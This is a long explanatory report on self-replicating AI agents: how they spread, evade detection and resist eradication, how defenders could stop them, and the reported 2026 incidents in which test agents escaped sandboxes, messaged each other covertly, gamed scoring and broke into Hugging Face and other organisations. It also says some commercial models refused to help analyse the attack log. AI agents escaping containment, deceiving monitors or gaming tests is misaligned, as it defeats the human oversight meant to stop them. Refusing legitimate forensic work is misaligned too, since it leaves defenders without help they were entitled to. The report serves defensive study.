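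That gap has probably narrowed a lot. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length doubles about every four months. If that pace has held since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, four doublings would have brought it to about 37 hours, or nearly a working week, by December 2026. Two more would bring it to almost four working weeks by August 2027. This extrapolation is for the strongest models, most of which run on their developers' servers, and it assumes that success at software tasks carries over to dealing with banks, customers and investigators.

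A population can tolerate mistakes that would ruin a single agent. If half the copies fail but each of the others leaves three successors, the population still grows, so the objection that AI agents are unreliable is weaker than it sounds. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If one falls for a fake job offer or uses a payment service that reports it to the police, thousands of others may do the same, so defenders who find one weakness may be able to use it against much of the population. Running several different models would reduce this risk, but the copies would need to manage software and hardware for each one.

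### Defenders improve too

Worms that sweep across the internet became rarer after the 2000s, though they are still possible. Rohlf attributes the decline to changes including faster patching, better detection, organised efforts to neutralise outbreaks and a less uniform internet. Attackers also came to prefer stealth, and found that a good exploit was worth more for spying or crime than for a conspicuous worm. He expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers, since a model that can find a flaw can also help fix it.

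Some of these protections work better against AI replicators than others. Faster patching still removes targets. A less uniform internet stopped worms that depended on one flaw, but it hinders an agent less if the agent can work out a separate attack for each machine. AI defence will also reach well-run companies first, whereas a surviving population would gather on machines that nobody maintains.

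After Palisade's paper came out, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. O'Reilly is probably right about such companies, but an established population doesn't need to get into them, because there are plenty of unmonitored computers elsewhere. Ladish's prediction goes well beyond his team's experiment, in which the copies faced no defenders.

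### Is there a point of no return?

Segerie argues that autonomous replication with full adaptation in the wild would be irreversible. A fully adapted AI, in his sense, can resist being shut down and can hide, for instance by altering its weights slightly so that the file no longer matches a known fingerprint. He says the original model would be on file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete it. Restarting every machine at the large cloud companies wouldn't help, because copies could lie dormant on private computers and people could launch new ones. Switching off the internet would cripple the supply chains that feed cities. A single copy left after any of these measures could start the growth again.

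The claim about file-sharing is already true in one sense, since nobody can recall the open-weight models that replicated in Palisade's tests. If eradication means making sure nobody can start another outbreak, it became impossible when the developers published those models. Removing every running copy is a smaller task and may still be possible.

A surviving copy could restart the outbreak only if the conditions that first allowed it still held. If cloud companies had learned to close the copies' accounts in three days instead of ten, or manufacturers had fixed the flaw the copies used, the survivor would leave fewer than one successor on average and its line would die out. A copy that had been dormant for a year would also have old exploits and an outdated model. To recover, it would have to find a new way to spread and use it faster than defenders could block it.

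The argument assumes full adaptation, and that assumption contains much of the conclusion, because a population that can always avoid detection and shutdown can't be shut down. The practical question is how much real agents can adapt when people are trying to stop them. Small models have left useful notes for later copies, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its code to get past security controls. Both are examples of adaptation, but neither faced an opponent that was also adapting. Segerie himself thinks that early versions with incomplete adaptation will probably be "very dumb" and that society could stop them if they became disruptive enough, though he is very unsure how competently it would respond.

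### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Two mathematical results sometimes come up as evidence that containment can't work. In *Computer Viruses* (1984), the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every virus. Suppose there were a perfect detector, which examined any program and always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts:

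- If the detector says "virus", the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus.
- If the detector says "not a virus", the program spreads, so it is one.

The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, 2016) applied similar reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume that it could run any possible program on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating such programs in advance to check whether they cause harm, and the researchers conclude that this is infeasible in both theory and practice.

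Their proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. Suppose we take any harmless program and add an instruction to harm people once it has finished. The combined program causes harm only if the original one stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

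*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes how widely this result applies. It argues that Rice's theorem, which identifies properties of programs that no method can always decide, doesn't show that every trait of an intelligent machine is undecidable. Deciding whether a machine is contained may therefore be possible in theory.

If both proofs hold, they rule out a method that is right about every possible program, but defenders need much less than that. A company can block all unapproved software, which stops unknown viruses but also blocks harmless programs. It can stop any program after an hour without working out whether the program would stop by itself. Cohen also recognised that a virus can't spread between systems that share nothing, so cutting a network connection prevents spread through it, whatever the program on the other side would have done.

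Defenders could remove a population of AI copies without a perfect detector, as long as they kept removing copies faster than new ones appeared and the rest didn't become harder to find. Antivirus companies have stopped many viruses for decades while missing others, despite Cohen's proof that perfect virus detection is impossible. Because of that limit, a clean scan of every computer in the world wouldn't guarantee that no copies were left. Defenders could become confident that an outbreak was over only by watching for new infections.

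### Persistence and catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls autonomous replication an existential risk because it could make the loss of human control permanent, but a population of AI copies could also persist and be no more than a nuisance. The Conficker worm survived for years after defenders had cut off its operators, and most people never noticed.

An established population of AI copies would do some damage simply by supporting itself. If it made $200 million a year from fraud, its victims would lose at least that much. This would be a serious crime problem, but people already live with larger ones. To cause a catastrophe, the population would also need a way to do far more damage than supporting itself requires, and a reason to do it.

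Segerie thinks natural selection could make a population of AI copies more capable and more inclined to protect itself over time, because copies that are better at surviving leave more successors. Based on personal judgement rather than a model, he puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once AI has reached full adaptation, although he doesn't expect the first such systems to kill everyone.

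Selection cannot act on weights that are copied exactly, but it could still change a population quite quickly, because the copies' prompts, notes and harnesses can change and an agent can deliberately improve them before it makes the next copy. If defenders remove whatever they notice, copies that use little computing power and do nothing alarming will last longest, so selection might not favour aggression. That would make the population harder to eradicate but less harmful, at least while it was weak.

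A reply to Segerie is that fugitive copies would fall behind, because AI companies have far more computing power for research and a population in hiding couldn't improve its own models at the same pace. People will also deliberately give millions of other AI agents access to important systems, and a misaligned agent that already works inside a bank or an AI company may do more harm than one in hiding. The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going out of control on its own.

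The copies could improve without doing their own research, by downloading better open-weight models that fitted their hardware as developers published them, and giving each new model their notes and instructions. An outbreak that was only a nuisance one year could be much more capable the next, on the same machines. Defenders could use the same new models, usually with better hardware and access to stronger unpublished models, but they might not know which machines the copies were running on.

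## Which defences could stop or slow the spread?

Defenders can intervene at every step of the replication cycle, but each defence misses at least one kind of replicator. A company can close the accounts of agents that use its model, but this doesn't stop a model running on a stolen server. An internet provider can block an infected TV box, but not an agent that rents its GPU. Measures that make machines harder to enter are the most widely useful, because they work no matter who launched the replicator. Direct evidence is limited because the Palisade and Toronto teams left their target machines undefended, so most of what follows rests on how these replicators work and on experience with older malware.

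### Keeping the model and its accounts under control

A developer that keeps its weights private can stop a model from copying itself, and the large size of the weights file makes this easier. If the developer of a 5-trillion-parameter model let only 10 GB a day leave the servers that hold the weights, copying out the 2,500 GB file would take 250 days. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that some commercial labs have begun to introduce safeguards against models copying out their own weights.

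A limit like this wouldn't stop an agent that copies itself without its model's weights. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, consist mainly of a few text files and a connection to a model. The essay puts those files at about 50 kilobytes, and the weights that Palisade's agents moved were more than two million times larger. A 50-kilobyte transfer wouldn't stand out from ordinary traffic.

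But such an agent needs a company's model for every decision it makes, so the company can look for accounts that send nearly identical instructions and close them together. Some evidence suggests that companies can notice serious misuse. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out 80–90% of the operations. Claude's safety training didn't prevent the campaign, but Anthropic could find out about it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would have had no records to check.

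Closing accounts works less well if the accounts are stolen. The Toronto team kept its worm from using access keys for commercial models that it found on infected machines, but warns that a later worm could use them. That worm's requests would appear to come from a paying customer, and the model's provider would have to cut off the victim to stop the worm. An agent could also switch to another company's model, so the companies would have to warn each other quickly.

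*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that these agents will be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, though it doesn't present them as a likely existential threat. The comparison seems too pessimistic while only a few companies sell models that can keep such an agent running. It will seem more accurate once an open-weight model can do this, because the agent can then survive losing every account it has.

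### Blocking the way to the next machine

To spread, a copy has to find another machine and get into it. On many office networks, a computer that has logged in once can connect to most of the others. Guan and colleagues recommend two established alternatives. A zero-trust network checks who is making each request and whether they have permission. Segmentation divides the network so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs.

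The Toronto network had neither, and the researchers call it a worst case. The copies also kept a shared store of stolen passwords, so one copy could log in with a password another had just found. If each login had also required a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, most of those passwords would have been useless. The team didn't test either measure, so nobody knows how much less than 62% of the network the worm would have reached.

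Segmentation could also separate copies from the model they rely on. In the Toronto design, a copy on a machine without a GPU sends its requests to a model on an infected GPU machine. If a company allowed only a few named computers to connect to its GPU servers, and blocked connections to unknown servers outside, a copy on a receptionist's computer couldn't reach the model it needs to plan another attack.

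Limiting connections between different kinds of machine can stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected office computer infects, on average, 0.6 other office computers and 0.5 GPU servers, and each infected server infects 0.6 other servers and 0.5 office computers. Each infected machine then infects 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 others, so the outbreak grows, although neither group could sustain it alone because 0.6 is less than one. If a firewall between the groups cuts the 0.5 to 0.1, the total falls to 0.7 and the outbreak dies out, even if no machine is patched.

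*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar example for malicious instructions that pass between AI agents. The example has two classes of agent, and neither can sustain the spread alone. Their combined reproduction number (the largest eigenvalue of the table of infection rates) is 1.092, so the infection grows by about 9% per generation. Isolating the agents and stopping the instructions from persisting in their memory cuts the reproduction number to 0.381. At that rate, 100 infected agents would leave fewer than one after five generations. The inputs are assumed rather than measured, but the example is a good argument for placing barriers between groups even when each group looks safe by itself.

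Segmentation has to stay in place during the clean-up. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can take over the work of deleted ones and reinfect cleaned machines. Staff would therefore need to isolate a whole segment, clean everything in it and change its passwords before reconnecting it.

### Spotting a worm that has got in

The Toronto worm left clear traces that intrusion-detection software can look for. It made regular connections through unusual network ports, automatically added its own login keys to machines, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. But Guan and colleagues warn that the worm left these traces because they chose not to build in any concealment. A criminal's worm could use the administrator rights it gains to delete logs and imitate normal traffic.

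Air and colleagues list other signs that a model is being installed: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference servers and network scanning. They also explain that a simple rule wouldn't catch every copy, because their agents moved the weights with several different tools, sometimes downloaded them instead, and put the files and start-up scripts in different places each time.

The heavy computation is harder to disguise. The Toronto worm made hundreds of model calls for each target, which would keep a GPU busy whatever the worm named its files. A company that knows which jobs should be running on its GPU servers has a good chance of noticing an extra one. It should monitor the servers from somewhere the worm can't reach, such as the network equipment or the software that hosts the company's virtual machines.

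The worm spread slowly enough to give defenders time to respond, but many would detect it too late. It took about five days to reach half the network, while companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion. Guan and colleagues also expect such worms to spread faster as hardware and models improve. Companies therefore need much faster detection than they have now, and they should put it in place while these worms are still slow.

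### Cutting off downloads and rented computers

Once a copy has access to a machine, it needs model weights to run there. The operator of a public hub can remove the weights, but this would have stopped only the minority of Palisade's successful runs in which the agent downloaded them. Those agents were most often running on Claude Opus 4.6, which could also copy the weights from the previous machine, so a capable agent may well be able to use both methods.

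Removing the file would also disrupt thousands of legitimate users, some of whom will have kept copies that they can share elsewhere. A hub might help more by watching its downloads. If a replicator fetched its model for every new copy, requests for that file would double each time the population doubled, and many would come from unusual places such as home internet connections. The hub could warn internet providers while the outbreak was still small. A worm that carried its own weights would not show up in the download figures.

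Cloud companies have more power over a replicator that rents its GPUs, because they can switch off the machines it runs on, but it is hard to know which customer to cut off. METR thought AI agents could use shell companies or buy hardware in shops, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its analysis. Either would get round a check that only requires a company name and a working payment card.

Customer checks become more useful as a population of agents grows. METR's researchers disagreed about whether the weakest agents that could survive would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100 GPUs. Renting that many would cost roughly $220–350 million a year, and a single new customer spending that much would attract attention. If the agents split the spending across 1,000 accounts, each account would still spend more than $200,000 a year, and the agents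 would need 1,000 identities that passed a check. If cloud companies shared the details of accounts they had closed for fraud, each account caught could expose others. A few dozen copies paying a few dollars an hour could still go unnoticed for a long time.

If the replicator hijacks servers with suitable GPUs, their owners have to stop it. These servers do a narrow range of jobs, so owners can block all unapproved software more easily than on an office laptop. They can also keep the servers off the public internet. There are fairly few of these machines, and securing them would do a lot to preserve the shortage of exposed GPU servers that limits replication today.

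### Protecting household devices

Makers of household devices can do the most good before selling them, by giving each device its own password, setting it to install updates automatically and closing the connection point for developers that Anthropic's researchers left open in their network test. The UK has banned universal default passwords on consumer smart devices since 2024. The same rules require manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates but set no minimum period, so a company can comply by offering updates for a very short time.

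Shops and online marketplaces can stop selling devices that come with a backdoor or never receive updates. This keeps the number of vulnerable devices from growing but leaves the existing ones in people's homes. If households replace a fifth of the remaining devices each year, about half will still be in use three and a half years after the last sale.

An owner can put a TV box on a guest network, away from the family's computers, and replace it when the manufacturer stops updating it. Few people will do this without a reason, so internet providers matter more. They can block the traffic a worm uses to find new devices and tell customers that something in their home is infected. In the Mirai outbreak, providers appear to have greatly reduced infections this way, mostly without waiting for owners to act.

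Providers could also block the traffic between the parts of a model split across 15 boxes in different homes. That would stop the model without anyone having to clean the devices, but it will no longer work once a capable model fits on one device.

### Four kinds of replicator compared

The ratings below assume that defenders are looking for the replicator and that it makes some effort to hide. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, since nobody has tested the four cases side by side.

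| Where the copy gets its model | Detection | Cut-off point | Likely residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model, over the internet | Good: the company receives every request | Strong: the company closes the accounts | Small: inactive text files, and copies using stolen keys or another model |
| Rented GPUs | Fair: the copy resembles an ordinary customer | Strong once found: the cloud company stops the machine | Small to moderate: copies with careless providers, and saved weights |
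| Stolen GPUs | Good on monitored servers, poor on neglected ones | Moderate: each owner has to act | Moderate: copies on servers that nobody checks |
| Household devices | Poor for owners, fair for internet providers | Weak: many providers and makers have to act | Large: copies on devices without updates |

When defenders close one route in the table, a replicator can switch to another. An agent that loses its accounts might rent a GPU, and one that can't rent might try to steal computing power. Each switch usually forces it onto a weaker model or slower hardware, which helps defenders even if some copies survive. Blocking the first three routes but ignoring household devices would still leave a population of replicators, though for now they would be slow and make frequent mistakes.

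Clean-up has to cover more than the model. Matsuoka points out that replacing a model doesn't remove a malicious skill, an add-on that gives an agent extra instructions. An agent that can alter backups might also add the instructions to them, so that they return when staff restore the system. The lightest kind of replicator could restart from an old backup of a 50-kilobyte folder, so defenders need to keep backups where the agent can't change them.

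### Should developers keep publishing weights?

Three of the four cases involve open-weight models. Once such a model is public, nobody can recall it or stop people from training away its refusals. Guan and colleagues say that even perfect controls at AI companies would have had no effect on their worm, because it never contacted those companies.

Improving a published model can also be very cheap. Guan and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who raised a 32-billion-parameter model's performance on hacking tasks by over 40% with 8 hours of H100 time, which costs $20–32 to rent. A developer that tests a model only as released may therefore underestimate what other people will soon be able to do with it.

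Defenders have good reasons to want open weights too. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to search for weaknesses without revealing them to an outside company. Researchers can study a replicator without a company closing their account during the work. The Toronto experiment would have been much harder to run on a commercial service, which might have refused the task or changed the model between trials.

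A government can also cut off access to a hosted model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. A Canadian security team that relied on one of them could have lost it over a weekend. Being able to cut off a whole class of users would be useful in an outbreak, but the order also gives defenders outside the United States a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw.

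Still, open models probably matter more to someone launching a replicator than to most defenders. A defender can usually use a model hosted by a company, since finding and fixing flaws in one's own network is legitimate work. An attacker who uses one leaves records and may lose access at any moment. Hosted models are also stronger, so defenders who can use them start with an advantage.

Whether to publish a model's weights is best decided model by model. Withholding a model no better than those already public would achieve almost nothing. But the first open-weight model that could run on a cheap device and manage the whole replication cycle would remove a limit that protects millions of households today. Before publishing a small model, a developer could test it for this ability with a strong harness and some inexpensive extra training. If the model could replicate, delaying its release would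 give device makers and internet providers time to prepare. The delay might last only months, because other developers are also improving their small models, and it would help only if someone used the time to secure the devices.

### Does AI-assisted patching favour defenders?

Guan and colleagues propose running the same kind of agent on one's own network to find and fix weaknesses before a worm arrives. Their results suggest that the agent would be better at this than at attacking. The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but took control in only 44%. Most failures came from faulty attack code, which a defender doesn't need. A defender's agent can also log in with permission and read a machine's settings directly, whereas the worm had to infer them from outside.

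Defenders also have a harder task because they must find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a machine has five flaws and an agent has an 82% chance of finding each, it will find all five only 37% of the time (0.82^5). Three independent searches would raise that to 97%, but searches by one model aren't fully independent, because it may overlook the same flaw each time. The Toronto agent sometimes focused too much on harmless services and missed the real weakness. It also reported flaws that didn't exist, and staff would have to sort through those false alarms.

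Stronger models have done well outside purpose-built laboratories. Guan and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating agents that outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on a live company network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of severe software flaws. AI can clearly find flaws at a scale human testers can't match, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on how quickly the fixes are installed.

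Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers. The Toronto worm succeeded in most of its attempts to exploit newly disclosed flaws, and the researchers think such a worm could incorporate a new disclosure within hours.

The race then depends on how long it takes to install a patch after a flaw is disclosed. If a company patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines every seven days, 61% are still exposed after five days, which is how long the Toronto worm took to reach half its network. If it patches half every two days, only 18% are still exposed. AI could help with much of the work between disclosure and installation. Guan and colleagues call for automated checks that a flaw is real and that a patch fixes it, and for forecasts of when patches will arrive. Companies are often delayed by testing, because a bad update can stop a factory or a hospital system, so reliable automated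 tests might save more time than finding flaws faster.

Outdated software is only part of the problem. The Toronto team also planted default passwords and careless settings on its machines. An agent can correct these as soon as it finds them, without waiting for a manufacturer to release a patch. Fixing configuration is therefore the most promising place to start, and a company can do it today with models it already has.

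For companies with competent staff, AI-assisted patching probably favours defence, since they can use stronger models than the worm, search their own machines with full access and install the fixes themselves. It doesn't help devices that nobody updates, such as off-brand TV boxes whose makers have stopped issuing patches. AI will make flaws in these boxes easier to find, and for many of them only attackers will act on the results. Unless makers have to support these products for as long as people use them, the remaining defences are internet providers' filters and households' willingness to throw the boxes away.

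## Who could respond to an outbreak, and with what emergency measures?

In the first days of an outbreak, most of the response would come from the companies whose computers and networks the copies were using. Governments can demand reports and get warrants, but few of their powers work within days and hardly any work abroad. Proposed last-resort measures, such as shutting down the internet, would do enormous damage and probably leave copies behind.

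The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence of how a real response might go. It wasn't a case of replication, as no account describes an agent copying a model to another machine. Every agent depended on a model running on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could stop them all by ending its tests. Even so, OpenAI took more than three weeks from its first security alert to end the tests for good.

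### Who noticed, and how long it took

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards off, to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring system.

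The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to the test, and the on-call team lets the test continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server for software packages. It takes the server offline and rebuilds it. |
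| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
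| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test again. |
| July 20 | OpenAI ends the test, and evidence emerges that both companies are investigating the same attack. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the remaining models of the family mainly responsible. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, using monitoring software in which a language model sorts real threats from routine alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 58 hours passed between the agents' first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server and their last recorded action, which came after the security team cut network access. That is much shorter than the typical 10 days, but the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator access on several clusters.

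Some of the delay was avoidable. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, an article drafted with Anthropic's Claude, reports that Hugging Face admitted its software had connected the signs of the attack but hadn't rated it serious enough to wake the on-call staff. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because the alerts at OpenAI on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack.

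OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using the package server to pass messages. When a second alert came eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the messages or see why they mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's teams also failed to share information with each other, which should be much easier than sharing it between countries.

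It isn't certain how much of the attack the defenders stopped. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on July 12, a day before Hugging Face cut their access, but couldn't establish why. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response, so the public account of it comes mainly from OpenAI.

Stopping the first group of agents didn't prevent later ones from using what they had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. In an outbreak, defenders would have to find the stolen keys and notes as well as the copies of the AI.

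A response like this might be good enough against a slow replicator. OpenAI ended the test twelve days after the agents reached the internet on July 8. If a replicator doubled every three days, one copy would have become 16 in that time, and defenders could clean 16 machines. The same response would be far too slow against a replicator that copied itself every hour, as Palisade's agents could on prepared servers.

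### Commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable.

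The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later managed the spread in Anthropic's device test. They ran it on their own hardware, so none of the stolen passwords in the log left the company. With its help, they finished work in hours that would usually take days.

The refusals therefore hindered the investigation but not the detection, and they seem to have delayed Hugging Face only a little. Most victims would be worse off, because Hugging Face is an AI company with its own GPUs and people who know how to run a large model, while a hospital might have neither. Hugging Face advises organizations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model that can run on their own machines. AI companies could also approve incident responders in advance, so that the filters let the responders' requests through.

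### What Anthropic's searches found and missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three organisations. At first Anthropic could reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest break-ins dated from April, about three months before the search.

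In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security system automatically removed the package after about an hour, the quickest response in any of these cases, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In another case, an internal research model recognized that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic later restarted the model from different points in that run, and in most attempts it continued the attack. A model may sometimes stop an attack on its own, but defenders can't rely on that.

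The first search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

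The first search used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, which was quick but incomplete. Applying a crude test to everything is slower but easier to trust, and the same would probably be true when searching a company's network for copies. Anthropic also had the great advantage of complete records of its own models' actions, which nobody would have for an open-weight model.

Anthropic also checked whether its current monitoring would catch these incidents. One type of monitor uses a model's written reasoning to check for sabotage and recklessness after the event. It would have missed the PyPI attack because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, so when an agent misjudges its own situation, its actions are better evidence than its written reasoning.

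Under OpenAI's new response plan, a monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers. These rules reverse the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the plan covers only OpenAI's models on its own computers, so it would do little once copies were running elsewhere.

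### Shutting down the internet

If companies failed to stop an outbreak, a government might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) assessed three of these in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened people on a catastrophic scale. Such an AI would be far more dangerous than any replicator in the 2026 experiments.

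The first measure is a global internet shutdown, which could work in three ways.

1. **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of those providers, and most are probably based in other countries.
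2. **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations operate its root servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more feasible route. But many networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need to look anything up.
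3. **Disconnecting the hardware.** Shutting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and cutting key undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points in all, as well as satellites and private cables, so some connections would survive.

Any of these measures would interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial systems. The number of people harmed would depend on how long the interruption lasted and how well hospitals and utilities had prepared.

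A shutdown also would not remove any copies. It would immediately stop an agent that sends its requests to a company's model, or a model split across TV boxes in different homes. A copy with its own model on a GPU server would keep running and could still spread through its office network. If nobody removed any copies during a one-week shutdown, the outbreak would resume with at least as many as before. Defenders would have to use that week to clean machines, without online updates or email.

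### Electromagnetic pulse

One emergency measure would be to detonate a nuclear warhead high above the atmosphere to destroy the hardware that the AI runs on. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Near its peak, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long.

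Vermeer estimates that the field from one detonation would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also need to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

Nobody knows how much equipment the pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed because its long cables pick up more energy. So the pulse might leave many of the AI's servers intact while cutting power to hospitals and water pumps. Servers with generators could keep running, and a weights file on an unplugged drive would have a good chance of surviving.

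Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that if the authorities know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power to that data centre or region. This seems clearly right, and the case against a pulse is even stronger for household replicators, because the pulse would do far more damage than two million TV boxes could.

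### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third measure is to release specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread to as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would follow the rogue copies from machine to machine and delete them.

Either kind could in principle use the same flaws as the replicator to go wherever it had gone. A hunter that also patched each machine would remove copies and leave fewer machines to infect. It could plan its attacks in well-equipped data centres, while the rogue copies would be limited to the hardware they could steal.

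Both kinds would be risky because they would themselves be replicators. They would break into private machines, which they would slow down and might damage, and their makers might lose control of them. Vermeer doubts whether a hunter could be both free enough to beat an adaptable opponent and constrained enough to stay under human control. A built-in kill switch would help with the clean-up, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The replicator could also lock the hunter out of a machine by closing the flaw it had used to enter.

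Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though they remain speculative. They are also the only measure of the three that targets the copies themselves. A limited version seems worth developing for networks whose owners agree to it, where the tool can use an administrator's login and doesn't need to spread by itself.

### Who has the authority to act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report within 72 hours. If a self-replicating AI doubled every three days, 100 copies would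 grow to 200 in 72 hours and 3,200 in 15 days.

The gaps in the laws matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so lawyers could dispute whether that incident qualified.

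SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Small models like those in the Palisade tests are probably far below that threshold. If a criminal launched a worm built on one of them, the model's developer might have no duty to report it and might not know about it. The first reports would probably come from victims and security companies. Hugging Face told the police and the public within days, but two of the organisations that Claude broke into couldn't have reported the break-ins because they hadn't noticed them.

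Cleaning other people's devices requires separate legal authority. Since 2016, a US federal court rule has allowed a single warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In earlier clean-ups, the FBI could use a delete command or a backdoor that was already there. If a replicator had neither, officers would have to break into each device themselves and might disable it by mistake. A security company that did this without the owner's permission could be committing a crime. More simply, internet providers can usually disconnect an infected customer under their terms of service.

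The US president can also close or take over wire communications during a war or the threat of one, under the Communications Act of 1934. No one has tested whether an AI outbreak would count as a threat of war, and the law doesn't apply to networks abroad.

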